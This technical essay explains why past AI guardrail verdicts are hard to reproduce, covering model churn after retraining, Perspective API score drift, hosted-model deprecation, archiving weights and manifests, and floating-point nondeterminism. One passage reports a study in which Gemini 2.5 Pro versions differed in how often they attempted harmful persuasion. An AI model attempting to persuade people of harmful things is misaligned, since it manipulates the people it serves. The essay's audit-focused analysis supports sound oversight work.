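# Reproducing Past Guardrail Decisions: Versioned Model Weights, Hashed Rulesets and Enforcement Logs

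## What goes into a guardrail verdict

A guardrail is a check outside an AI system's main model that decides whether to let through a user's input, the model's output, or an action that an AI agent (a model that calls tools and acts on other systems) is about to take. Its decision on one case is called a verdict, which can be to allow, block, or escalate to a person.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's question-answering assistant, uses one guardrail for users' questions and another for the model's answers. According to the developer page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the input guardrail tests each question for a jailbreak, an attempt to get the system past its restrictions, and returns pass or fail. The output guardrail compares the drafted answer with a numbered list of exclusions, including personal data and political rhetoric, and returns the numbers of any that apply. Guardrails for agents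 usually sit at the gateway between the agent and its tools. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a service that intercepts each tool request at this gateway, outside the agent's own code, and tests it against the rules before the tool runs.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) points out that operators can update a separate guardrail without touching the main model. This makes past verdicts harder to reproduce, because the guardrail that gave a verdict in March may not be the one running in September.

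Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, note that an operator may owe an account of a decision to end-users, other operators, regulators, courts or oversight bodies, depending on the circumstances. A blocked user wants to know whether the block was a mistake, and an incident investigator wants to know why a harmful request got through. A regulator may ask whether the controls a company described were in force on a certain day. A court may have to decide whether the company's account of a single decision is accurate.

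### Three kinds of check

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule in code. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example for a refund agent, written in Cedar, a language for permission rules. The rule permits a refund if the user is John and the amount is below $500, and the engine denies everything else by default. A reader can check any case by hand. However, the plain-language requirement above the code limits refunds to "$500 or less", so it allows a refund of exactly $500, which the code denies. An auditor who had kept only the plain-language requirement would get that case wrong.

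A learned classifier contains no such rule to read. It is a model, a long calculation whose result depends on its weights, which may number in the billions. To train it, developers collect examples, label them safe or unsafe, run the model on them and adjust the weights in small steps until the outputs mostly match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that in this traditional method the classifier is never given the written policy behind the labels and learns only the patterns the examples share. Developers therefore have to retrain it when the policy changes.

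A guardrail model usually outputs a score. The moderation models that OpenAI offers developers return a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. A higher number means greater confidence that the content belongs in the category. An operator who uses the scores chooses the threshold at which the guardrail starts to block.

The third kind of check is a model that takes the written policy as part of its input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives a policy and a piece of content, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. The operator can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. *LPG* (2026), a paper on faster guardrails of this type, describes this as their advantage over classifiers with a fixed list of harms. GOV.UK Chat's guardrails similarly make a further call to a language model with the rules in the prompt.

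One verdict may combine these kinds, resting on two models and a rule, for example. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power. In some domains, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that a slower policy-reading model then judges. AWS lets a rule depend on earlier events in the session or on a content-safety score that another guardrail produces at that moment.

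### The verdict as a function

A single formula covers all of these cases:

v = D(x, c; W, P, t, E)

Here v is the verdict and D is the decision procedure. The terms before the semicolon come with the case, and the operator or its supplier controls the rest.

- **x** is the input: the message, answer or proposed action under judgement.
- **c** is the context: conversation history, retrieved documents, and the state of the user or agent, such as an account's earlier violations.
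- **W** is the weights of whatever models take part.
- **P** is the ruleset, the written conditions and lists, in code or in plain language.
- **t** is the threshold. Strictly it belongs to the ruleset, but operators often tune it alone, so it gets its own letter.
- **E** is the serving stack: the software, hardware and settings that run the model, including any settings for random sampling.

Some guardrails need fewer terms. The refund rule has no W, and its t is the 500 in the code. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studies language models that judge agents' conduct, and expresses the verdict as a function of only the policy and the record of what the agent did. That is enough for an experiment that holds each model fixed, but reproducing a verdict months later requires that someone kept the model as well as the policy and the record.

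A hash identifies W or P more reliably than a name, since the file behind a name can change. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and as NIST, the US standards agency, defines it, it depends on the file's entire contents. If one weight or one comma differs, the hash in practice differs too. But nobody can rebuild a file from its hash, so an operator who kept the hash and lost the ruleset could only use the hash to recognise the right file if it turned up.

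### One blocked message

Suppose a hardware shop uses a learned classifier to screen messages to its support chatbot. A customer asks, "How do I open a shed padlock without the key?" The classifier scores the message 0.71 for illicit advice. The ruleset blocks messages that score at or above the threshold for that category, and the threshold is 0.70, so the guardrail blocks the message. This example is invented, but researchers have measured several of the effects described below.

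The first input is **x**, the message. Adding "my" before "shed" might lower the score to 0.60, so a summary of the message cannot replace its exact text.

The verdict can also change when the message stays the same but the context **c** changes. If the customer had said two turns earlier that the key fell down a drain, a classifier that receives the whole conversation might return 0.40. Text with no bearing on safety can also change the verdict. She et al. ran five guardrail models on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without five retrieved Wikipedia passages attached. The harmless passages flipped 10.9% of input verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across the models, and 72% of those flips replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Output verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases. A single passage produced most of the effect. If the shop's guardrail receives retrieved product pages along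 with the question, a log of the question alone omits part of what the guardrail judged.

Context also includes running counts. If the shop blocks anyone with three flagged messages in a day, the count at that moment is part of c. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide AI rules, uses the number of distinct users on a channel over 24 hours as an example, and requires operators to retain such state as an input to the decision. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), any auditor can reproduce the scores from the agent's path so far, the proposed action and the shared state at the time, if the policy is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. Where a language model does the judging, the paper suggests treating its call as another step in the recorded path. This preserves the model's answer, but an auditor can't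 recompute it.

A change in **W** is harder to notice. The supplier upgrades the classifier, and the padlock question now scores 0.64 and passes, although nobody edited a rule. OpenAI warns customers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, so policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. Its code examples use a model name ending in "latest", and a log that records only that name does not identify the weights. If the old weights are gone, the old verdict usually cannot be recomputed.

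If the shop changed **P** to move illicit advice from its "block" list to its "escalate" list, the same 0.71 would send the message to a member of staff. For models that take the policy as input, the wording matters as well as the substance. Weng and colleagues gave four judge models the same agent records under a strict and a lenient version of one policy. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe, as it should. They also tried rewrites that three annotators had certified as equivalent in meaning. These still flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the jitter that appears when the identical prompt runs again. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such excess, so the problem may be shrinking. Still, keeping the exact text of a policy is easy, and it rules out rewording as the reason a verdict changed.

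Raising the threshold **t** to 0.75 lets the message pass with its score unchanged. This change is the easiest to make and perhaps the easiest to forget, since it can be one number in a settings file.

The remaining input is **E**. Computers round arithmetic results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and serving software chooses the order partly based on how many requests it is processing together (the batch). In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and then varied only the serving conditions. At full 32-bit precision, changing the batch shape altered no labels. Under bf16, a 16-bit number format with fewer digits, the same kind of change shifted predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points, and most of the labels that flipped came from near-tied predictions. When every condition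 was identical, the scores matched bit for bit.

Those classifiers sorted text such as film reviews and news topics, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for a commercial guardrail. If anything, the study's way of counting flips would understate the shop's problem, because a label in the study changes only when another class overtakes the leading one. The shop's verdict changes as soon as the score falls from 0.71 to 0.69, even though illicit advice is still the classifier's top answer.

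### Lookup, re-run and re-evaluation

When the customer complains in the spring, the shop can do three different things with the old case.

| Operation | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Someone reads the stored verdict, and nothing runs | What did the operator record at the time? |
| Re-run | The guardrail computes the verdict again from the original x and c, with the W, P, t and E then in force | Does the recorded verdict follow from the guardrail as it stood? |
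| Re-evaluation | The guardrail judges the original x and c with today's weights or rules | What would the verdict be now? |

A re-evaluation may be enough for a customer who only wants an answer about the padlock. The investigator and the court need the re-run, because a lookup makes them rely on the operator's log, and a re-evaluation tests a different guardrail from the one that made the decision.

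Confusing a re-run with a re-evaluation can make a sound system look broken. *Quipu* (2026) describes a database that checks proposed changes against rules, and reports a test in which one rule was amended partway through. Fifty changes had satisfied the old rule. All 50 verdicts came out the same when re-run with the original rule and data, but all 50 changes failed when re-evaluated under the amended rule. Someone with only the latest rules would have wrongly counted 50 errors. The test also included six denials, but for these only the rules that had applied could be confirmed, because the database deliberately discards rejected changes. This is a problem for guardrails because people's complaints are often about rejected cases.

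*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) makes a similar distinction for its rule engine for company agents. Its "re-execution" runs the current implementation on frozen inputs, which is close to a re-evaluation, but the purpose is to test the software rather than reconsider a case. Its "historical replay" is a re-run that reconstructs the decision under the policy version and date handling that governed the original request.

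They also list what has to stay the same for the engine to return the same decision: the request, the policy version, the way it extracts features from supporting documents, the threshold for accepting a document, and the way it handles evaluation time. The list is short because no language model takes part in the final decision. But model weights are easy to overlook even in a system designed for replay, and the list omits those of the small trained scorer that rates the documents. New weights could push a document across the threshold.

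Software products blur the distinction further by using "replay" for all three operations. In Lumyn's *Replay guarantees* it means a re-run, in which the same stored record under the same software version gives the same verdict, provided that the record includes the results of any outside calls. Three others use the word for re-evaluation. Styra, which sells a management tool for rule engines, has a replay button that loads the old input into the current policy. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, defines "deterministic replay" as judging old proposals under new policy or state. The open-source tool auditable replays a decision against the current live state. NVIDIA's promotional page *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* offers stored logs and a history of policy revisions, which amounts to a lookup.

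CapFence's documentation uses "replay" in both of the computing senses. *Replayability* introduces it as judging a past decision against the current policy, then recommends it to auditors as proof of which controls were in place at an earlier date, which a run under the current policy cannot provide. *Replay Engine Model* is more careful and describes replay as a recorded event plus a selected policy. In its example, the first version of a policy sends a $5,000 payment for approval and the second denies it. Elsewhere, the documentation advises incident investigators to replay against the policy used at the time before comparing a proposed update. CapFence can therefore re-run the rules behind a past decision, as long as the operator still has the old policy file and selects it.

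## Why a retrained classifier cannot reproduce its earlier verdicts

After the hardware shop's supplier upgraded its classifier, the padlock question's score dropped from 0.71 to 0.64 and the question passed, although nobody had edited a rule. A toy classifier shows how this can happen. It stores one weight per word, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and turns the total z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). For the padlock question, it adds 0.50 for "padlock", 0.30 for "without", 0.20 for "open" and −0.10 for "key", and ignores the other words. The total is 0.90, which gives a score of 0.71.

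The supplier then notices that the classifier blocks people who ask how to open a paint tin without a screwdriver. Its developers add some of these questions to the training data with the label "safe" and train again. Training lowers the weight for "open" to 0.05 and the weight for "without" to 0.13, because both words appear in the new safe examples. The padlock question now totals 0.58 and scores 0.64. None of the new examples mentioned a padlock, and the weight for "padlock" is the same as before, but the verdict changed because both kinds of question use the weights for "open" and "without".

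A real guardrail model shares its weights much more widely. No single weight belongs to a word or a type of harm. A large part of the model takes part in every score, and each training step adjusts a great many weights at once. If training moves each weight w_j by a small amount Δw_j, the score s of a message x changes by approximately

Δs(x) ≈ Σ_j (∂s(x)/∂w_j) · Δw_j

Each weight changes a message's score by the amount the weight moved, multiplied by how sensitive the score is to that weight. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training examples, without keeping the sum of these changes at zero for a message from last March. That message's score therefore drifts, and its verdict flips if the score crosses the threshold.

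An old rule is much easier to restore than an old classifier. If someone lowers the refund limit from $500 to $400, an engineer can restore the old limit from a one-line note of the change. A retrained classifier has no clause to change back. Retraining replaces its numerical weights, and nobody can work out the old weights from the new ones alone. Running the new model on an old message therefore re-evaluates the message rather than reproducing the earlier verdict, however similar the two versions are.

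### Churn

Researchers use the word churn for the share of cases on which two successive versions of a classifier disagree. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, write it as

C(A, B) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[h_A(x_i) ≠ h_B(x_i)]

Here n is the number of cases, h_A(x_i) is the old version's verdict on case i, and h_B(x_i) is the new version's. The term 1[...] equals 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise. An operator doesn't need to know the correct verdicts to measure churn, so they can measure it on ordinary traffic while both versions are still available.

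Their example compares a classifier that is 90% accurate with a successor that is 91% accurate. Out of 100 cases, the old version gets 10 wrong and the new one gets 9 wrong. At best, the new version repeats 9 of the old mistakes and corrects the tenth, so the two disagree on 1 case. At worst, it corrects all 10 old mistakes and makes 9 new ones, so they disagree on 19 cases.

When there are only two possible verdicts, the versions disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. This gives

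C = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB

where e_A and e_B are the two error rates and e_AB is the share of cases that both get wrong. Setting e_AB to 9% gives churn of 1%, and setting it to zero gives 19%. The sum of the error rates is therefore an upper limit, which Watson-Daniels and colleagues also prove. There is a lower limit too: a classifier can't become one percentage point more accurate without changing at least 1% of its verdicts. An improvement in accuracy guarantees some churn, and the accuracy figures alone don't reveal how much.

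Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained neural networks on income, credit and mortgage data. They compared a network trained on a random half of each dataset with one trained on all of it. Accuracy was largely the same, but between 4.2% and 5.8% of predictions flipped. When the first network was trained on 95% of the data instead, between 0.7% and 2.9% flipped.

Churn can be much higher when training data is scarce. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of chemistry classifiers on random resamples of the same data. The two classifiers in each pair differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of molecules. Averaging several networks, each trained on its own resample, cut the disagreement by 40% to 54%. Such averaging makes updates less disruptive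 for users, but it can't replace the old model, because a successor would need zero churn to reproduce every old verdict, and would then repeat every old mistake too.

### Perspective API before and after retraining

Perspective API, a widely used moderation service, provides an example of churn. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which is roughly the likelihood that a comment will drive people out of a discussion.

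RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences for testing whether language models produce toxic text, includes Perspective scores from before September 2020. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023. Both times, a prompt (the opening part of a sentence) counted as toxic if it scored above 0.5. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, but the counts in its table give about 46%.

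Although toxic verdicts fell overall, the later version marked 232 prompts as toxic that had previously passed. Around 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic, so the verdict changed for roughly a tenth of the 99,000 or so prompts over the period.

Many of the new verdicts look like improvements. In 2020, Perspective gave the prompt "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" a score of 0.84 and "Are you developing an IoT product" a score of 0.78. In 2023 it gave them 0.11 and 0.02. A website that blocked comments scoring above 0.5 would have blocked both in 2020. If the person who posted the first one had complained in 2023, the website could have rescored the comment and reported 0.11, but that would not have explained the block or confirmed that Perspective had caused it.

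The changes also affected research that relied on stored scores. HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models, had used Perspective to score the output of 37 models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of text scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in the ranking. An OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd.

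Many studies also mixed old and new scores. They kept the published labels for the prompts and scored only the models' continuations with the current service. This made models look less toxic than they did when the same version scored both prompts and continuations.

An enforcement log can also end up mixing verdicts from different models if an operator updates only some of them. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) proposes re-scoring only the items whose correct label is most uncertain, because re-scoring perhaps billions of items after each new model costs too much. This makes sense for tagging a photo library, one of the paper's examples, but in an enforcement log it would overwrite some of the original verdicts.

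### The same data with a different seed

New training data causes churn, but even retraining on the old data may not bring the old verdicts back. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) provide evidence of this in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. In 40 separate runs, they fine-tuned (further trained) a language model to detect toxic text, using the same dataset, ToxiGen, and changing only the random seed. A seed is the starting value for a program's random numbers. Here it set the initial weights of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples.

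The researchers compared the results with a published model of the same design and discarded the versions that performed clearly worse, leaving 35. They repeated the experiment with a second model and dataset and kept 16 of 20 versions.

At least two of the first model's 35 versions disagreed on 34.2% of the test texts, and at least two of the second model's 16 versions disagreed on 23.9%. Gomez and colleagues summarise this as about 30% of texts whose verdict can change with the seed. This measure counts a text if any pair of versions disagrees, and 35 versions make 595 pairs. An operator who retrains once has only one pair, so the average disagreement between pairs is a better guide. By that measure, retraining on identical data with a new seed would have changed an average of 8.3% of verdicts with the first model and 6.9% with the second.

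These models were not especially accurate. The first reference model, which was already published, was right on 83.4% of the ToxiGen test texts but only 58.1% to 67.8% of the texts in the other three test sets. The second scored between 56.9% and 66.9% across the four. These figures are for the reference models, not for each retrained version. The test sets contain a lot of implicit and deliberately difficult material, so a guardrail on ordinary traffic would probably change fewer of its verdicts when retrained.

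However, the cases people complain about are rarely ordinary. Gomez and colleagues found that models disagreed more on texts that had also divided human annotators. If contested verdicts tend to involve such texts, they are more likely to flip than the average churn suggests. The models also disagreed on some texts where the annotators were unanimous. Gomez and colleagues consider verdicts arbitrary if they depend on the random seed, and this objection would apply even if the operator could reproduce them.

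### Newer guard models

Successive releases of a guard model often differ by much more than the random seed. Meta's Llama Guard is a family of openly downloadable models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists the general model from which Meta built each generation: Llama 2 for the first (2023), Llama 3 for the second, Llama 3.1 or 3.2 for the third, depending on its size, and Llama 4 for the fourth (2025). According to *ReasoningShield* (2025), Meta also added harder training cases, support for eight languages, a standard list of hazards and, in the fourth generation, the ability to judge images. Llama Guard 4 is therefore a different model from Llama Guard 1, trained for a similar job.

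In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset for testing guardrails, Llama Guard 1, 2 and 3 score very differently on the same risk categories, but category totals don't show which individual verdicts changed. Comparisons between different developers' models give a rough idea of how many verdicts a complete replacement might change. Weng and colleagues found that pairs of language models judging identical records of agents' conduct agreed on 63% to 88% of them, so an operator who swapped one of these judges for another could expect 12% to 37% of verdicts to change. An upgrade within one product family might well change fewer, since the developer is aiming for similar behaviour.

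Work on general language models suggests that nobody can reliably identify the changed cases from the new version alone. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive releases of open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They studied negative flips, where the old version was right and the new one is wrong. For instance, when asked to choose the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly picked the blue whale, but the newer Qwen3 picked the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, depending on the models, and each new version failed between 17 and 40 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

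Sheng and Lu then tried to predict which answers would flip. The old model's low confidence explained only some of the flips, and no signal worked best for every task and update. Several of the signals come from running both versions on the same case. As a safeguard, Sheng and Lu suggest sending high-risk cases back to the old model. An operator who had deleted the old weights could use neither those signals nor the safeguard.

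Verdicts can also change when the operator has not changed the guardrail. Some guardrails are probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity instead of the text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept such probes and their thresholds fixed while updating the main model. They had set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the first phase, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the second phase, which used different kinds of update and a different input format, it doubled in two of nine tests and fell by at least half in another. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

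This barely showed in a common measure of classifier quality, how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, which moved by no more than 0.0058 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same while many harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim could restore the 1% rate in the first phase by using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold. But a matching rate doesn't mean that the probe flags the same prompts as before. For this kind of guardrail, W includes the main model's weights, so an operator who archived only the probe would be missing most of W.

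Other designs add a learned component that changes more often than the classifier does. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) attaches probes to an existing safety classifier. The probes estimate whether each verdict conflicts with the operator's policy, and the system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. When traffic changes, the operator updates the probes and leaves the classifier alone if possible. In a test with 100 such changes, updating the probes within a limited labelling budget was enough in 79 cases. This avoids a lot of retraining, but one unchanged copy of Llama Guard 3 could then be part of dozens of successive guardrails, each giving slightly different verdicts.

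### Rebuilding the old model

An operator who has lost the old weights but still has the training data and code might try to retrain the model. In principle this can work, because the same computation on the same inputs should give the same weights.

"The same inputs" means more than the same code and data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists other factors that jointly determine a trained model with them, including settings such as the learning rate, the random numbers drawn during the run, the software down to the compiler version, and the hardware. Recording the seed may not be enough to recover the random numbers, because the way many machines share the work can affect which numbers the program uses where. Rounding differences like those in the serving stack also arise in training, where each one changes the weights that the next step starts from and can grow over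 thousands of steps.

The training data may also be incomplete. The operator may have deleted some messages at a user's request, or corrected labels without keeping the originals. Reusing the same random seeds cannot make up for missing data.

Recent work has made some training runs reproducible. Hatta reports that Chen and colleagues reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, six open-source and one commercial. Their method records the random values used during training, replays them in the second run, and patches operations that would otherwise vary. Hatta also cites guidance from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, that training can be repeatable on one platform and software release. PyTorch's developers don't generally guarantee identical results between different kinds of processor. For large language models, the cost of retraining is a further obstacle.

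Retraining may well reproduce a small classifier that was trained on one machine, but only if the operator prepared for this before the original training run. The operator would have had to save the data, the order of examples, the random values and the software, and would still need suitable hardware. Saving the finished weights would have been easier. To confirm that the rebuilt model matches the old one, the operator would also need something from the original to compare it with, such as a hash of its weights.

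A nearly identical rebuild can still give different verdicts. The Open Source AI Definition, a 2024 standard from the Open Source Initiative, asks developers to give enough information about their data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, which is useful for studying or modifying a model. Gomez and colleagues' 35 models were close to equivalent in overall performance, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 8.3% of texts.

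### Hosted services

Many operators never have the weights. They send text to a provider's server and get back a score, so the provider decides when the model changes and how long each version stays available.

Pozzobon and colleagues note that Perspective did not allow requests to earlier versions. Jigsaw ran an announcement group, but warned there that scores might change without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of a method for making language models less toxic that had been accepted for publication only a couple of months earlier. Its average worst-case toxicity had dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement that explained the difference, and couldn't tell from outside which part of the system had changed.

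Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date, users won't be able to run even the latest version, let alone the one from 2020.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, published an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use it to look up what the service returned for one of those texts around the time of collection, but not to re-run the model or score a comment that was never in the datasets. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions.

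Other services name their models, but some names identify the model more precisely than others. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025) identifies the OpenAI model it tested only by the alias "omni-moderation-latest", which Hartmann and colleagues criticise because the model behind it may change. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate speech in German newspaper comments, specifies the stable version of OpenAI's moderation service from June 2024, so readers can at least tell which period's model produced the results.

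An API version usually identifies the format of requests and responses rather than the model weights behind them. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compares five commercial moderation services in a table that gives an API version for each but a model version for only one.

Even a precise date doesn't help once the provider has withdrawn the model. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether language models would try to persuade people of harmful things. Google's hosted Gemini endpoints changed twice during the project, and Google deprecated earlier versions as it released new ones. In the paper's tests, the March, May and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro differed clearly in how often they attempted harmful persuasion or refused, and the June version behaved much more safely. Gemini is a general model rather than a guardrail, but a guardrail that puts its rules in a hosted model's prompt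 depends on the same kind of endpoint.

| What the log names | What it identifies | When a re-run is possible |
|---|---|---|
| A "latest" alias and the date of the call | Whatever model the provider was serving that day | If the provider can match the date to a model and still run it |
| A dated model version | One release, provided that the provider left it unchanged | Until the provider withdraws access |
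| A downloaded model and its hash | One exact file | While someone keeps the file and can run it |

An alias does give the operator improvements without any code changes. For a busy website with few disputes, this may matter more than being able to reproduce an old verdict. A dated version lets the operator decide when to switch and measure churn beforehand, but only until the provider retires it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new research projects use downloadable models with clear versions instead of closed services.

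Retraining produces a new set of weights, and a developer can keep the old set too. Old verdicts become impossible to reproduce only if nobody kept the old weights, or if the people who need to run them can't get access. For a hosted service, access may be the only obstacle. If Jigsaw has kept its 2020 model, it could still re-run the arthropod sentence after Perspective closes, but the website that blocked the comment could not.

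## Archiving the weights and getting the same output from them

Suppose the hardware shop's supplier kept the weights of the classifier that scored the padlock question at 0.71. To get the same score again, the supplier also needs the program that turned the customer's words into numbers, the software that did the arithmetic, and the settings of both.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a system in which a language model checks documents against regulatory requirements and gives each one a label such as "Satisfied". Suzuki treats anything that can change an output, other than the inputs, as part of the configuration to record. For a guardrail, this rule gives the following list.

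| Item | What it does | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads as numbers | Its vocabulary and settings files |
| Prompt template | Wraps the message in fixed text, such as instructions and a list of harms | The exact text, including spaces and line breaks |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights to a general model | The adapter and the model underneath it |
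| Numerical precision | Sets how many digits the computer keeps | The number format and any compression of the weights |
| Threshold | Turns a score into a verdict | The value for each category |
| Decoding settings | Control how the model picks each token it writes | Temperature, length limit and random seed |
| Inference software | Runs the model | The program, its libraries and its settings |
| Hardware type | Does the arithmetic | The model of processor and the driver version |

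The prompt template is easy to overlook. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) used Llama-Guard-3-8B, one of Meta's guard models, to judge whether other models had refused harmful requests. Each request and response was passed to it as a two-turn conversation in Llama Guard's chat format. Entering the same words without that format would give the model different tokens and might change its verdict.

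An adapter is useless without the exact model it modifies. One of the guardrail classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), for example, is an adapted version of Meta's general model Llama-3.1-8B. An operator who plans to download that model again in five years is relying on Meta to still offer it.

Some operators speed up a model by lowering its precision to 8-bit integers, which requires a scale for converting between the integers and the original numbers. Kasa and colleagues found that if the software recalculates this scale for each batch, one person's text can affect another person's result. In batches of 256, swapping the other texts changed about 3.7% of labels for the most sensitive design they tested. Fixing the scale in advance removed the effect.

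They found a larger effect from padding, the filler that software adds so that all texts in a batch have the same length. In classifiers built on GPT-2, an older language model, a different padded length changed about a fifth of labels, including some assigned with high confidence. The filler came before the text and shifted the position number of every word, so the model received a different input. Other designs, including one built on the newer Qwen3, had no label changes. Most recent guard models probably avoid the problem, but an operator with an older classifier may need to archive the padding rule too.

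The choice of inference software can affect a model's output even when the settings look the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), switching only the inference software changed a 7-billion-weight chat model's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts by 8.9 percentage points.

Hardware has a similar effect. Suzuki ran the same software and settings on two types of GPU, the graphics chips that run most large models. In 650 cases where the model received identical prompts, 30 labels changed. A second machine with the same type of GPU as the first changed nothing, even eleven days later. An archive therefore needs only a machine of the same type, not the original.

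### Identifying and storing the files

To identify the archived files later, the operator can hash each one and list the hashes in a manifest. Years later, an auditor can hash the files again, and if the hashes match, the contents haven't changed. The manifest should also name the hardware type, which has no file to hash. Hatta's requirements for a reproducible AI system include a similar description of software and hardware, which others can check by hash.

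A matching hash doesn't guarantee the same output. Some software compresses the weights to 8 bits as it loads them, so the model can compute with different numbers even though the file on disk hasn't changed. Conversely, saving the weights in another file format changes the hash, even if every number stays the same. It is safest to keep the original files and record any conversion.

A digital signature on the manifest adds evidence of who approved it. The operator signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text. An intruder who swapped the weights and changed the hash in the manifest to match would invalidate the signature. But an operator who swapped the weights could sign a new manifest, so a signature alone protects against intruders and accidents but not against a dishonest operator.

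Storing the weights costs little compared with running the model. A guard model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 GB. Weekly releases would take up 832 GB a year, which would cost about $17 a month to store, assuming a price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month. If only a 40-million-weight adapter changed each week, each version would add 80 MB, and a year's 52 adapters plus one copy of the underlying model would take up about 20 GB. The software adds some gigabytes, but many versions can share it.

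### Why identical weights can give different scores

Even with every item on the list in place, the classifier might return a slightly different score. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by Horace He and colleagues from September 2025, illustrates the consequence with two sums:

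(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. Both sums equal 0.1 in exact arithmetic. In the first, the computer adds 0.1 to 1e20 and has no digits left to record the change, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second, the two huge numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1.

A model adds up long lists of numbers of different sizes, and because of rounding, the order of addition affects the last digits of its results. Horace He and colleagues took eight numbers that should add up to zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different answers.

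This doesn't explain why the order would change from one run to the next. He and colleagues argue that the main cause is not the one commonly given, that a GPU does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. They repeated one large matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. The operations that a language model uses to produce an answer normally add in a fixed order, as long as the inputs have the same shape.

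The shape changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people's requests are waiting. A large batch gives every GPU core a whole list to add up. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each list between several cores and adds their subtotals at the end, which changes the order of addition. The shop's classifier could therefore give the padlock question slightly different scores on a quiet Sunday and a busy Monday, even with the same weights and message.

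To measure the effect, He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights. They set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness by making the model always pick the highest-scoring token. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

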